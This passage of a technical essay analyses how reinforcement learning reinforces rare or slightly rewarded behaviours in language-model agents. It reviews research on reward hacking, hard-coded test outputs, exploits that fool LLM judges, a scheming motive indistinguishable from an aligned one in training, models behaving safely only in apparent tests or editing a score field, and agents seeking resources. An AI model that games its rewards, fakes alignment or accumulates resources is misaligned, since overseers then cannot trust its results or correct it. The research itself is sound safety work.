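A policy also learns slowly when nearly all the actions it is likely to take earn about the same reward. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that the expected gradient for an input shrinks towards zero as the standard deviation of its reward does, even when the average reward is far below the best possible. In a simplified model, the time needed to learn to favour the right answer grows at least in proportion to one over the variance of the reward. The earlier result for a rare action, a wait of about 1/(2·p0·δ), has the same form because a rare right answer among many equally bad ones produces a small variance.

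They checked that this isn't merely a matter of too little exploration. In one set of experiments, they first trained small networks to give several labels to each example, then rewarded a single label. For some examples, the network had hardly ever given that label. There were so few labels that they could compute exact gradients without sampling. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training on the correct labels did so quickly.

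In a benchmark of text-generation tasks, three of seven datasets contained many inputs of this flat kind. On one, which asks questions about stories, reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.10, while reinforcement learning after a supervised phase reached 0.54. Higher learning rates and more random sampling did not improve on 0.10. Adam, an optimizer that rescales updates, did not solve the problem either, because it rescales the update for the whole batch, and the flat inputs still contribute almost nothing to that update. A supervised phase with 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual steps gave 96% of the reward reached with a full supervised phase. The language models, GPT-2 and T5-base, were small.

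The rewards in the running example are successes and failures with a standard deviation of 0.4, so the example is not flat in this sense, but hardly any of that variation comes from the request. Asking or not asking contributes a variance of p(1 − p)δ², or about 0.000004, out of a total of 0.16, which is one part in 40,000. The other causes of success and failure will dominate the update. Supervised training on examples in which the agent asks could avoid the problem completely by making requests common before any reward arrives.

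In their 2025 paper, Razin and colleagues extend the argument to reward models. They prove that training can be arbitrarily slow even with a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly, if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to produce. To test this, they took an accurate reward model, squeezed its scores together without changing their order, and used it to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. The squeezed scores had a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for five less accurate reward models. The language model improved significantly more slowly with the squeezed scores than with less accurate reward models.

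Across the reward models, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with how much the training reward rose after one pass through the data. Variance matters largely because the training method, RLOO, subtracts a baseline from the rewards but doesn't divide by their spread. A reward can therefore consistently favour the useful step and still have almost no effect on training if the advantage is small.

### Dividing by the spread

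Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The resulting number determines how strongly training pushes the model toward or away from that answer. If half the answers in a group earn 0.500 and half earn 0.501, the average is 0.5005 and the standard deviation is 0.0005, so the pushes are −1 and +1. A group with equal numbers of failures and passes would get the same pushes. In a group of 16 where only one answer earns 0.501, that answer gets a push of +3.9 and each of the others gets −0.26. GRPO could therefore reinforce a request that reliably earned an extra 0.001 as strongly as it reinforces correct answers.

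This doesn't help in the running example, because the margin there is a difference between two noisy success rates. Each job earns 0 or 1, and at a success rate of 80% the standard deviation is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. Dividing by 0.4 turns the push for a successful request from +0.2 into +0.5 and the push for a failed one from −0.8 into −2. The average push rises from 0.02 to 0.05, but its noise rises by the same factor of 2.5. The agent's behavior changes faster, but the statistician still needs 2,900 requests to detect the margin. A margin of 0.02 paid as a fixed bonus on top of the pass-or-fail reward would be easier to learn, but it would still be only about 0.05 after the division in any group where some answers passed and others failed.

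Pass-or-fail rewards can also give every answer in a group the same score, so that none of them gets any push. Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026) calculate in *Goldilocks RL* that this happens to a group of G answers with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the success rate on that prompt. With 16 answers, it happens in about 3% of groups at a success rate of 80% and in about 85% at 99%. Mahrooghi and colleagues trained a second, smaller network to choose questions of middling difficulty, where rewards vary most, and five models then needed 28% to 64% fewer training steps to match ordinary GRPO on a large set of mathematics problems. Choosing questions this way strengthens the signal for anything that affects success, which would include small instrumental steps.

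Groups in which every answer gets the same reward are common in practice. In a run on mathematics problems with 8 answers per group, *EP-GRPO* (2026) found them in 58.77% of 16,882 training steps, and the share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. In those steps, only the KL penalty changed the policy, pulling it back towards its starting point. If earlier training had made a rare request more frequent, these steps would make it less frequent again.

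This changes if the reward contains a small extra term, such as a bonus for speed. In groups where every answer passes, only the bonus varies, and GRPO scales its differences up to the size that pass/fail differences would have. These groups become more common as the model succeeds more often, so a tiny bonus could have more influence late in training. The scaling also amplifies accidental differences, such as a reward model's slightly different scores for equally good answers. *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (2026), a theoretical study of models that handle images and text, warns that normalizing a sum of rewards on different scales can amplify noise from the components that vary least.

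### Delay and the end of the episode

At the discount factor of 0.99 used earlier, a reward 500 steps away counts for 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.0066, of its full value. Suppose an agent working through a long stream of jobs can set aside computing time that raises its success rate by 0.02 on one job 500 steps later. After discounting, that gain is only 0.00013 in the training signal. Rewards from nearby jobs are barely discounted, so they add nearly all their noise. Even if the noise came from just one nearby job, the agent would need about 23,000 times as many trials as before, or some 67 million. With a discount factor of 0.999, the delayed gain would keep 61% of its value, and the agent would need fewer than three times as many trials as before.

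Discounting does much less harm when the only reward comes at the end, because it shrinks the rewards for success and failure by the same factor. The margin therefore stays the same size relative to the noise, and dividing by the spread restores the updates to their original size.

Much language-model training doesn't discount at all. Razin, Zhou and colleagues treat the whole answer as one action, and note that one could equally treat it as a sequence of steps with a discount factor of one. In the GRPO set-up that Mahrooghi and colleagues describe, every token of an answer gets the same advantage. A request in the first line thus gets as much credit as the final answer, which favours steps whose benefits come late. *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) proposes a version with token-level discounting, but its experiments cover only two sizes of one model, one mathematics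 benchmark and one random seed. It is too early to tell whether such methods will spread.

The length of an episode can matter more than the discount. Suppose an episode consists of ten jobs and the reward is the number completed. The agent can ask for resources once at the start, which raises the success rate on all ten. The margin is 0.2 jobs, ten times as large as for a single job, while the standard deviation of the reward is only about three times as large. The statistician would need about 290 requests instead of 2,900. People who train agents on longer tasks may therefore unintentionally strengthen the signal for general-purpose preparation, because it helps repeatedly before the agent is rewarded.

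A gain that arrives after the episode is scored, however, adds no reward. If the agent saves computing time that only its next episode can use, the margin in the training signal is zero, however much the saving is worth later. If saving also lowers the success rate on the current job by 0.001, the margin is −0.001, and direct reinforcement will slowly make saving rarer. This can change when one episode can affect the reward in another, for example through files the agent leaves behind. An agent that has learned to care about finished jobs in general might still save the time, because it would also value jobs finished after scoring ends.

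## Can training reinforce what an agent seldom tries?

So far, the agent in the running example has started with at least a 0.1% chance of asking for extra computing time. Many useful steps may start out far rarer. Training gives no credit to a step that never appears in the samples, however much it would help.

Under a method such as GRPO, the pushes toward or away from the answers in a group add up to zero. With a softmax policy, this leaves the score of any action missing from the group unchanged. The action's probability can still drift as the other scores change, but this drift doesn't depend on whether the action helps. A request with a starting probability of 1% appears in about 15% of groups of 16 answers and about 47% of groups of 64. If the starting probability is one in a million, a run of a million episodes has a 37% chance of containing no request.

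### The likelier of two equal options takes over

Geodesic, a group that researches AI alignment, published three toy models in 2026 that show how much the starting mix matters. In the simplest, the agent has three actions, two of which earn the same reward while the third earns less. With exact gradients, whichever good action starts out likelier comes to dominate. Both have the same advantage, but the update multiplies it by the action's probability, so the likelier one's score rises faster. The gap between their scores grows at the rate

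(π(a) − π(b)) (r − J),

where r is the reward that both earn and J is the policy's average. This stays positive as long as a is likelier than b and the agent still sometimes takes the worse action.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They showed that the difference in e^(−θ) between two equally rewarded options never changes. For example, suppose an agent initially finishes its jobs in one way in 2% of episodes, uses an equally good way in 1%, and does something worse in the other 97%. When the worse behaviour has fallen to half of all episodes, the ratio between the two good ways has grown from 2:1 to 6:1. When the worse behaviour is down to 1%, the ratio is about 50:1. The rarer way first rises from 1% to about 7%, then declines.

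Barzdukas and colleagues left open whether the rarer good option eventually vanishes. It does if each option has its own score, θ. Updates to the scores always sum to zero, so as the worse option's score falls without limit, the good options' combined score must rise without limit. The difference in e^(−θ) between the good options is fixed, so only the likelier one's score can rise without limit, and the rarer one's probability falls to zero.

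When training uses sampled episodes, chance can give one action a head start. Geodesic started simulated runs with the two good actions equally likely, and the runs ended with very different mixes of the two. Larger groups and a lower learning rate reduced the differences between runs.

### A rare action that pays better

In another of Geodesic's models, an agent can solve 80% of its tasks honestly. Failing earns nothing, so an honest attempt earns 0.8 on average, while a hack always works and earns 1.0. If honest attempts and hacks start out equally likely, the agent learns to hack. If hacks start out much rarer, it first learns to do the tasks honestly and shifts to hacking only with more training. Under the model's exact equations, the agent always ends up choosing the action with the highest average reward, so a low starting probability delays hacking but does not prevent it.

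The length of the delay depends on the margin. Once honest work dominates, the condition that Mei and colleagues derived for three actions implies that hacking gains on it when hacks are at least twice as common as failures. In the earlier example of the agent that often gave up, the corresponding ratio for asking was 20. With only two actions, an action that starts at 0.1% takes about 2,500 units of time to reach 50% if its margin is 0.2, and ten times as long if its margin is 0.02.

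A slightly better method can also become less likely relative to a more common one early in training. Suppose the policy's average reward is still 0.1 below what the common method earns, and the better method earns 0.02 more than the common one. The better method then gains on the common one only if the agent uses it at least 83% as often. Until the agent has nearly stopped failing, a small advantage in reward can't make up for much of a difference in starting probability.

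In Geodesic's simulations with small samples, the same starting mix led to different outcomes depending on which actions were sampled in the first few steps. Some runs learned the hack from starting mixes that led to honest work when training used exact gradients for the same number of steps.

### Motives that look the same in training

Geodesic's remaining model replaces actions with three motives. One seldom leads to success. The other two, one aligned and one misaligned, succeed equally often during training, but only the aligned one still leads the agent to complete its tasks in new situations. Training rewards only the result, so these two motives behave exactly like the two equally rewarded actions above. Geodesic ran three versions with different starting mixes of motives. Their training results were indistinguishable, but only the version that began with more of the aligned motive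 did well in new situations.

This matters for whether training produces a learned goal. In the earlier example, where the agent can't request resources during training, it might be disposed either to finish jobs by whatever means would help or to follow the usual procedure. If both dispositions complete 80% of jobs, the reward favours neither, and the one that was more common beforehand will tend to prevail. Only an agent with the first disposition will start requesting resources when that becomes possible.

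Geodesic mentions a reason why the starting mix might not determine the outcome. An AI that only pretends to behave well, because it has a scheming motive, may sometimes misbehave in training too. The scheming motive would then get slightly less reward than an honest one, so the honest motive could become dominant even if it started out much less common. By the equations above, though, this would take a very long time if the lapses reduced reward only slightly. Geodesic also says that its toy models don't prove that language models behave the same way. The models cover one task and three options, and the results depend on the softmax form.

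Barzdukas and colleagues tested the idea in language models. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on example answers to multiple-choice questions labelled A or B. Half of the answers came from "Alice", who answers A questions correctly and refuses B questions, and half from "Bob", who does the reverse. The model then answered under each name about half the time. Reinforcement learning on A questions alone made it answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although the questions were identical apart from the label.

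In a variant that tested rare policies, Barzdukas and colleagues mixed example answers from three policies, each of which answers questions labelled with years up to a cutoff and refuses later ones. The policy with a 2024 cutoff supplied 80% of the examples, the 2025 policy 15% and the 2026 policy 5%. They then trained the model on 2025 questions, which both the 2025 and 2026 policies answer, and the 2025 policy came to account for 81% of responses. Further training on 2026 questions, which only the 2026 policy answers, brought that policy to 96%.

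The policy that started at 5% therefore lost to a more common policy when both earned the same reward, and won when it was the only one to earn any. But the researchers built these policies in deliberately, and each answer includes the name of its policy. The differences in reward were also very large, because a refusal earns nothing.

### How long a rare hack takes to spread

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) measured the spread of hacking in 325 training runs under 33 recipes, each a combination of starting model, task order, learning rate and number of answers sampled per task. They used GRPO to train models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters on programming problems, in environments with one of two loopholes. In one, the model could write the function that tests its own code. In the other, code passed if it gave the right outputs for the examples in the prompt. They define the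 onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts hack.

Models that hacked more before training did not necessarily reach onset sooner, and some that seldom hacked at first picked up the exploit quickly. Sampling more answers per task could make onset earlier, which Deng and colleagues attribute to a greater chance of discovering a rare hack. Starting with easy problems also led to earlier onset than many other orders. The researchers suggest that this order concentrates hard problems late in training, when few correct answers compete with the hacks.

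Repeated runs of the same recipe also differed, so Deng and colleagues built a simulator, SimHack, to predict the range of outcomes. For each task, it stores the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. It samples answers from these probabilities, then updates them for all tasks by rules fitted to real runs. After fitting it to 10 runs of the smaller model, they used it to predict the onset of hacking in the larger model under eight recipes not used in the fitting. Its median predicted onset was off by 11.3% on average, and its ranking of the recipes correlated at 0.85 with the true ranking. Using five real runs of each recipe to predict five others gave an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, so chance considerably affected single runs.

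The average of 11.3% includes an error of exactly zero for the recipe with a learning rate of less than half the default. Deng and colleagues count runs that never reach onset as reaching it at the final step, so the zero probably means that hacking seldom took over at that rate. Without this recipe, the average error is 12.9%. They also used the simulator to choose four task orders, and in real training these delayed onset by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary ones.

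The hacks earned much more reward than honest attempts. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing either the real tests or the loophole's check. On a problem where honest attempts always compile and pass half the time, they earn 2.0 on average, while a working hack earns 3.5. That margin is 43% of the maximum reward, compared with 2% in the running example. A hack can also stand out immediately, because GRPO gives a large push to an answer that is the only success in its group. A successful request for computing time can't, because 80% of jobs succeed without one. If the starting rate poorly predicts the spread of such profitable hacks, it should be an even worse predictor for a step worth 0.02, because luck and the choice of recipe can more easily outweigh a small margin.

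One result suggests that training can reinforce a rare behavior if it works on many tasks. When code only had to pass the examples in the prompt, most programs that passed them but failed the real tests were initially wrong attempts at a solution. Programs that hard-coded the expected outputs were much rarer, yet they came to dominate. In the toy model with two equally rewarded actions, the more common wrong attempts would have dominated instead. Hard-coding plausibly spread because it works on almost any problem, whereas a wrong algorithm that happens to fit the examples is specific to one. In the fitted simulator, reinforcing a hack on one task makes hacking more likely on others. Requests for extra time could spread in the same way if they help a little with every kind of job.

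### Does reinforcement learning find anything new?

A language model's starting probabilities come mostly from the base model, which was trained on large amounts of text without reinforcement learning. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR, in which a program checks the answer, can teach behaviour that the base model doesn't already produce.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that training mostly can't reinforce what a model seldom tries. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Trained models did better with one attempt, but base models caught up and overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. During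 one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Base models could solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could.

They also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's answers, though they checked this on only two problems. Raising the number of answers per prompt from 8 to 32 helped slightly, but the base model still did better at large k. They left open whether training on a much larger scale would change the result.

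Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Across five models, ordinary RLVR changed pass@256 by an average of −0.5 percentage points. A group of answers that all fail produces no update, so training can't start on problems that the model can't yet solve. Cai and colleagues then ran three rounds of training. In each, they added a stronger model's worked solutions to 20 problems near or beyond this limit, followed by reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above the base models. A few examples can therefore supply the first successes that sampling doesn't produce.

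Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, showed that a model can sometimes learn to solve problems that it fails in every early attempt. They wrote a new family of programming puzzles in an invented language, and a model with 4 billion parameters solved none of them in 128 attempts each. Training with a pass-or-fail reward stalled. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions. They then used partial credit only as a warm-up and switched to pass-or-fail. For about 450 steps, or about 345,000 attempts at 768 per step, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. Then the success rate rose suddenly, and the trained model could solve the whole family.

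The training before reinforcement learning matters as well. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper on generating models of business processes, a Llama model with no supervised training on the task produced uniformly poor samples, so comparing them gave only noise, and the model settled at low quality. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) describes a sharp transition, with poor generalization when reinforcement learning followed 1,000 steps of supervised training and much better generalization after 2,000. Supervised training can also reduce the later gains from reinforcement learning. In *PriFT* (2026), a method that seems to have concentrated the model on fewer ways of solving problems produced a better starting model, but one that improved less under reinforcement learning.

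Yue's and Sun's teams agree that a pass-or-fail reward can't teach a model to solve problems on which it never succeeds. This limit matters a great deal for hard mathematics but less for small instrumental steps, such as asking for more time or saving a copy of one's work. These steps take no new skill, and a model trained on human text has probably seen many examples of both. A step that the base model takes 1% of the time has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in 256 samples. Both teams accept that training can make such behaviour more common.

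Training may reinforce a rarely tried step even when that step adds only a few percentage points to the success rate. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a base model with its trained version on 120 competition mathematics problems. The base model succeeded on 10.0% of attempts and the trained model on 19.3%. In 16 answers, the base model used 15.6 different openings on average, whereas the trained model used 3.2 and consistently began with "Alright, I have this problem". When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to start with "Alright" and let it write the rest, its success rate rose to 13.2%.

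After 460 training steps, the model had thus made a habit of one opening among many, worth about three points on its own. The advantage may have been larger in training, because the trained model's later choices could make the opening more useful. The opening may also have spread partly by luck, since training credits every word of a successful answer.

Most of the gain came from later choices. Zhang and colleagues let the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's preferred token at the positions, about 4% of the total, where the two models' top choices differed. This recovered 90.5% of the gain.

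### Steps that come up in reasoning

A model that reasons before it acts can find a useful step by considering what would help, even if it would otherwise seldom take that step. Suppose the agent in the running example considers what would help in one episode out of five and asks for computing time in half of those. Its starting probability of asking is then 10% instead of 1%, and the time it needs to reach 50% under the plain update falls from 2,700 units to 330.

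Reasoning can also help the agent choose when to ask for extra time. The average margin of 0.02 might come from one job in ten where extra time raises the success rate by 20 points, while it makes no difference on the others. If the agent recognizes those jobs and asks only then, the margin of a request is 0.2, and detecting it takes roughly a hundredth as many requests.

A model's reasoning is part of the sampled answer, so training reinforces it too. If the model writes that it should check which resources are available, then requests more and succeeds, the update makes both the check and the request more likely. A habit of checking could carry over to tasks with different resources.

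None of the experiments above tests this argument. Deng and colleagues switched off their models' thinking mode, and Geodesic's toy agents don't reason. Barzdukas and colleagues cite reports of models that reason about whether they are in training and what a grader would score best. These reports suggest that such thoughts occur, but not how often a model thinks of something as modest as asking for more computing time. Reasoning can also make a step rarer, since a model may consider a request and decide that two percentage points aren't worth bothering anyone for.

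If the agent does ask, a learned goal can lead to its first requests, and direct reinforcement can then make them frequent. After enough training, the agent might ask without any reasoning.

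## What happens when the reward slightly favours one behaviour?

In the running example, a request earns more reward because it makes the job more likely to succeed. A grader can also create a margin by giving slightly higher scores to answers that contain a certain phrase, or to agents that ask for extra resources, whether or not the phrase or the resources helped. The algorithm receives only the reward, so it reinforces the behaviour either way. Researchers can build such a margin into a reward on purpose, which makes its effects easier to study than those of a step that helps one job in fifty.

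### Equally good answers with different scores

Developers usually use a reward model to score answers that no program can check. The scores are continuous, so two answers almost never get the same one. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, argue that this is a weakness, because many prompts have several equally good answers. They judge a reward model by its discriminative ability, the probability that the better of two answers gets the higher score, and its specificity, the probability that two equally good answers get the same score. They count two scores as the same if they differ by less than a chosen tolerance.

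For the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", Skywork V1, a leading reward model, gave a score of −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, got −18.8. On eight such answers, with a tolerance of 3 points, the model's discriminative ability was 83.3% and its specificity was 25%. A policy trained on these scores would learn to name Djokovic, although Farah is just as correct.

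A reward model can have low specificity even if it never ranks a worse answer above a better one. Suppose good answers score one unit more than bad ones on average, and noise shifts each score by up to half a unit in either direction. No bad answer then outscores a good one. But the formula that Viswanathan and colleagues derive implies that the scores of two equally good answers still differ by more than a tenth of a unit 81% of the time. Because this noise depends on the content of the answer, it doesn't average out over training, and the policy can learn which content scores higher.

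To see how such differences affect training, Viswanathan and colleagues built a reward with a known flaw. It mainly favoured answers that followed precise instructions, but it also slightly favoured hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". They trained reward models on pairs of answers, and in most pairs only one answer followed the instructions. In the rest (10% of pairs in one version, 20% in the other), the answers were equally correct but only one hedged. They then used the reward models' scores to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters.

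The policies at first got better at following instructions, then got worse. In the 20% version, they hedged more and more at the expense of the task. After 32 steps, the model answered a riddle with "a Casino possibly a nightclub or a bar", and by step 112 it was adding "possibly" throughout the answer. The 10% version also got worse at the task, though less obviously. One would expect this order when the reward has a small margin next to a large one. Once most answers follow the instructions, GRPO's division by the spread of rewards enlarges what hedging adds, as it would a small bonus for speed.

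### Rounding the rewards

Viswanathan and colleagues propose replacing the reward model's continuous scores with a few classes. Their method scores each answer several times, switching off a random 2% of the reward model's units each time, to estimate how uncertain the score is. It then groups answers whose scores are probably within a set distance of each other and gives each group a whole number based on its rank. If one answer scores slightly higher than another because it hedges, and both fall into the same group, they get the same reward, so policy gradient has no difference between them to amplify.

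In the hedging experiment, models trained on rounded rewards hedged a little more than before but kept following instructions. On the riddle, the model had settled on an answer by step 64 and gave the same one at step 112. Cutting off extreme scores, a simpler remedy, worked well in the 10% version but failed badly in the 20% version.

They also trained the model with four existing reward models and two strengths of KL penalty, and tested it on instruction following (IFEval), school arithmetic (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (MATH). Rounding the reward scores improved the result by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons and made no significant difference in the other 14. The model solved 47.2% of the MATH problems before this training. With the weaker penalty, training on raw scores from the reward model GRM reduced this to 39.5%, while training on rounded scores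 gave 45.9%. With Skywork V1, the figures were 48.0% for raw scores and 49.6% for rounded ones.

The claim that rounding never did significant harm depends partly on how much the runs varied. With another reward model, Skywork V2, and the stronger penalty, models trained on raw scores averaged 51.6% on MATH, and those trained on rounded scores averaged 33.4%. One of the three rounded runs started answering the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question, which also happened in some runs on raw scores. All the experiments used one base model and GRPO. Viswanathan and colleagues warn that rounding could slow learning and so lower the best performance a model reaches.

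Rounding doesn't always remove a small margin. Suppose each class is one unit wide and a habit adds 0.1 to an answer's score. If scores were spread evenly, the habit would move one answer in ten over a boundary, and each of those would gain a full unit, so the average gain would still be 0.1. The proof that rounding works assumes that noise never moves an answer across a boundary, and how close this is to true depends on the reward model. Rounding would also change nothing in the running example, where the rewards are already 0 and 1 and a request only makes a reward of 1 more frequent.

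### When a means earns reward of its own

A reward may also unintentionally favour a step that is useful for reaching a goal. People who compare an AI system's actions tend to prefer those that lead to good outcomes, and a reward model trained on their choices may then treat those actions as good in themselves. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, an assistant that assumes she likes them will cook more vegetables when it should look for healthier ice cream.

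They show how much damage this confusion can do in an example with three states. The agent earns nothing in the first state, where it spends most of its time because each attempt to leave succeeds only with a small probability ε. The second state, the means, costs 1 per step, but the agent must pass through it to reach the third state, the end, which earns a large reward M. The agent then returns to the first state.

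If M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a round trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. An agent that stops at the means and stays there earns −1 per step, the worst possible result. If the training reward gives the means +1 instead of the true −1, the means earns 1% as much as the end. Staying there then earns 1 per step, while the round trip earns 101/102, or about 0.99, so the best policy under this reward is to stay at the means forever.

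Marklund and colleagues treat the training reward as a blend of the true reward and the value of each state, and measure the confusion by the share of value in the blend. A state's value is the reward one can expect from that state onwards, compared with the average. With the numbers above, the best policy for the blend changes once value makes up just over 2% of it. They prove that for any fixed share of value, however small, this policy ends up at the means if M is large enough and ε small enough. They also prove that a common way of learning rewards from human choices can learn the value instead of the reward. This happens when people compare single steps with the consequences in mind, but the method assumes that they judge only the step itself. With longer sequences of steps, the learned reward is a mixture of the two.

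The result depends on the agent being unable to reach the end often but able to stay at the means as long as it likes. Both can be true in the running example. Suppose a job takes 20 steps, a request takes one, and the reward model adds 0.05 for each request because raters like agents that gather what they need first. An agent that asks once and then does the job earns 0.87 in 21 steps, or about 0.041 per step, while an agent that only asks earns 0.05 per step. If the agent can ask only once per job, the added reward does much less harm, raising the margin only from 0.02 to 0.07.

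These results describe the best policy under a flawed reward, and an agent in training may be far from that policy, for the reasons given earlier. An agent that has never made 20 requests in a row would have to discover that doing so earns more reward. Marklund and colleagues prove their result only for the three-state example, and they expect real reward models to mix reward and value less neatly. Mixing the two could also affect the goals a system learns. If training rewards requests as well as finished jobs, the system may learn to pursue the resources for their own sake and ask for them even where they plainly can't help.

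### How large the margin has to be

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured how the size of a margin and the frequency of a behaviour combine. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using another language model to judge its answers. Such judges sometimes accept nonsense, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The Qwen model produced such patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so Lyu and colleagues first taught it 14 of them by supervised training, each in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They defined each pattern's exposure as its frequency multiplied by the share of cases in which the judge accepted it.

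Across 36 runs with seven judges, at least one pattern spread in 12. The first pattern to spread was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but it was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of them. A pattern with twice the exposure took off in roughly half the time. Each pattern had collected between 234 and 804 rewards before it took off.

No pattern spread on easy problems, even when it earned about nine rewards per step. The judges accepted 61% to 67% of all answers to these problems, so a nonsense answer usually scored below average. On hard problems, the judges that could be fooled accepted only 19% to 23% of answers, and an accepted exploit got about 2.6 times the advantage it would have got on an easy problem.

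One run tested a small margin directly. Lyu and colleagues blocked the reward for the pattern that had spread in an earlier run and predicted, from exposure, that fake system messages would replace it. The judge accepted these messages 30% of the time and the policy's answers in general 26% of the time, a margin of 0.04. The messages did not spread in 300 steps. Instead, the policy began to boast that its answer was correct, a pattern that had lower exposure but that the judge accepted 61% of the time. As the boast spread, it raised the average above what the fake messages would have earned. This was a single short run, but it agrees with the calculations for the running example, in which a margin of 0.02 takes a very long time to show.

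In all six runs with only two patterns, exposure again predicted which pattern would spread first. In four of these runs, the judge accepted the rarer pattern more often, by 17 to 29 percentage points. The rarer pattern had replaced the common one by the end of three of those runs, but in the fourth it disappeared from the model's answers before it could spread. A difference in reward between two good options can therefore determine which one prevails late in training, provided the policy still produces the better one.

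### Habits that spread beyond the reward

When the reward favours a behaviour by a large margin, it matters how far the resulting habit extends. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, describes four environments, each with a loophole that the models weren't told about. Models often learned to exploit these loopholes. They behaved safely only in situations that looked like tests, copied text to do better on an automatic metric, claimed too confidently that their answers were correct, and altered a score field they could reach. Their ordinary performance sometimes stayed the same or even improved, and in those cases a developer tracking only that measure would not have noticed the exploits.

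The shortcuts transferred to other tasks only in limited ways. They also passed from one model to another trained on its outputs. In several cases, a shortcut learned through reinforcement learning was harder to remove than the same shortcut learned from examples. These results suggest that rewarding a trick doesn't automatically give a model a general tendency to look for tricks.

A small stylistic preference can still spread widely. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how several of the company's models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's responses. At the time, ChatGPT offered an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times the rate in other responses.

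OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. This percentage shows how consistent the preference was, but the preference could still be small on each answer.

The company applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as creature words became more common with those instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them, even though they earned no extra reward there. OpenAI's explanation is that the habit transferred, and that supervised training on the models' own outputs then strengthened it. It found many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" in the supervised training data for GPT-5.5. That model never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than its predecessor did.

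If a tendency to ask for extra resources behaved like this, a small reward advantage in one kind of task could make requests more common in others where they don't help. But while adding a word does no harm in almost any task, a request may take time or annoy someone, in which case later training would push against it.

### Spreading with no advantage at all

Policy gradient also credits parts of a successful answer that did not contribute to the success. Suppose the agent in the running example writes a stock phrase before half its jobs, and the phrase has no effect on the outcome. The updates to the phrase's probability after successes and failures cancel on average, so the probability can change only by chance.

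The formula for the noise in each update gives a rough idea of how far chance can move a useless phrase. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 16 episodes per update, a phrase that starts at 50% typically ends between 27% and 73% after 10,000 updates. With 1,000 episodes per update, it typically ends between 47% and 53%. A step with a margin of 0.02 would rise from 50% to about 97% in the same number of updates. A useless phrase that starts at 1% would typically end between 0.8% and 1.2%, even with 16 episodes per update. Chance can therefore shift a common habit a good deal, but it seldom makes a rare one common.

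Useless behaviour spreads more reliably when it accompanies something useful. Suppose the agent works carefully on 20% of its jobs. It completes 90% of those and 77.5% of the rest, for the usual 80% overall. It announces that it will double-check its work in 5% of the careful jobs and 1% of the others. Jobs with the announcement succeed 84% of the time and jobs without it 80%. The announcement therefore seems to have a margin of more than 0.04, twice that of a request for computing time, though it has no effect on whether a job succeeds.

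The effect of training on the announcement depends on whether it comes before or after the agent starts working carefully. If it comes after, the average push on the announcement is zero, but it still rises from 1.8% of jobs to 5% if training makes the agent work carefully every time. If it comes before, the agent is more likely to work carefully after making it, so training reinforces the announcement like any other useful step. The opening "Alright" in Zhang and colleagues' trained model may have become more common this way.

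Unnecessary reasoning can spread in two ways. A model may recheck a sum it already got right because careful answers tended to include such checks. If longer answers don't reduce the reward, nothing in training removes the check. A large network may also fail to separate announcing careful work from doing it, in which case an update that strengthens one strengthens the other, regardless of which comes first.

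### Telling exploitation from drift

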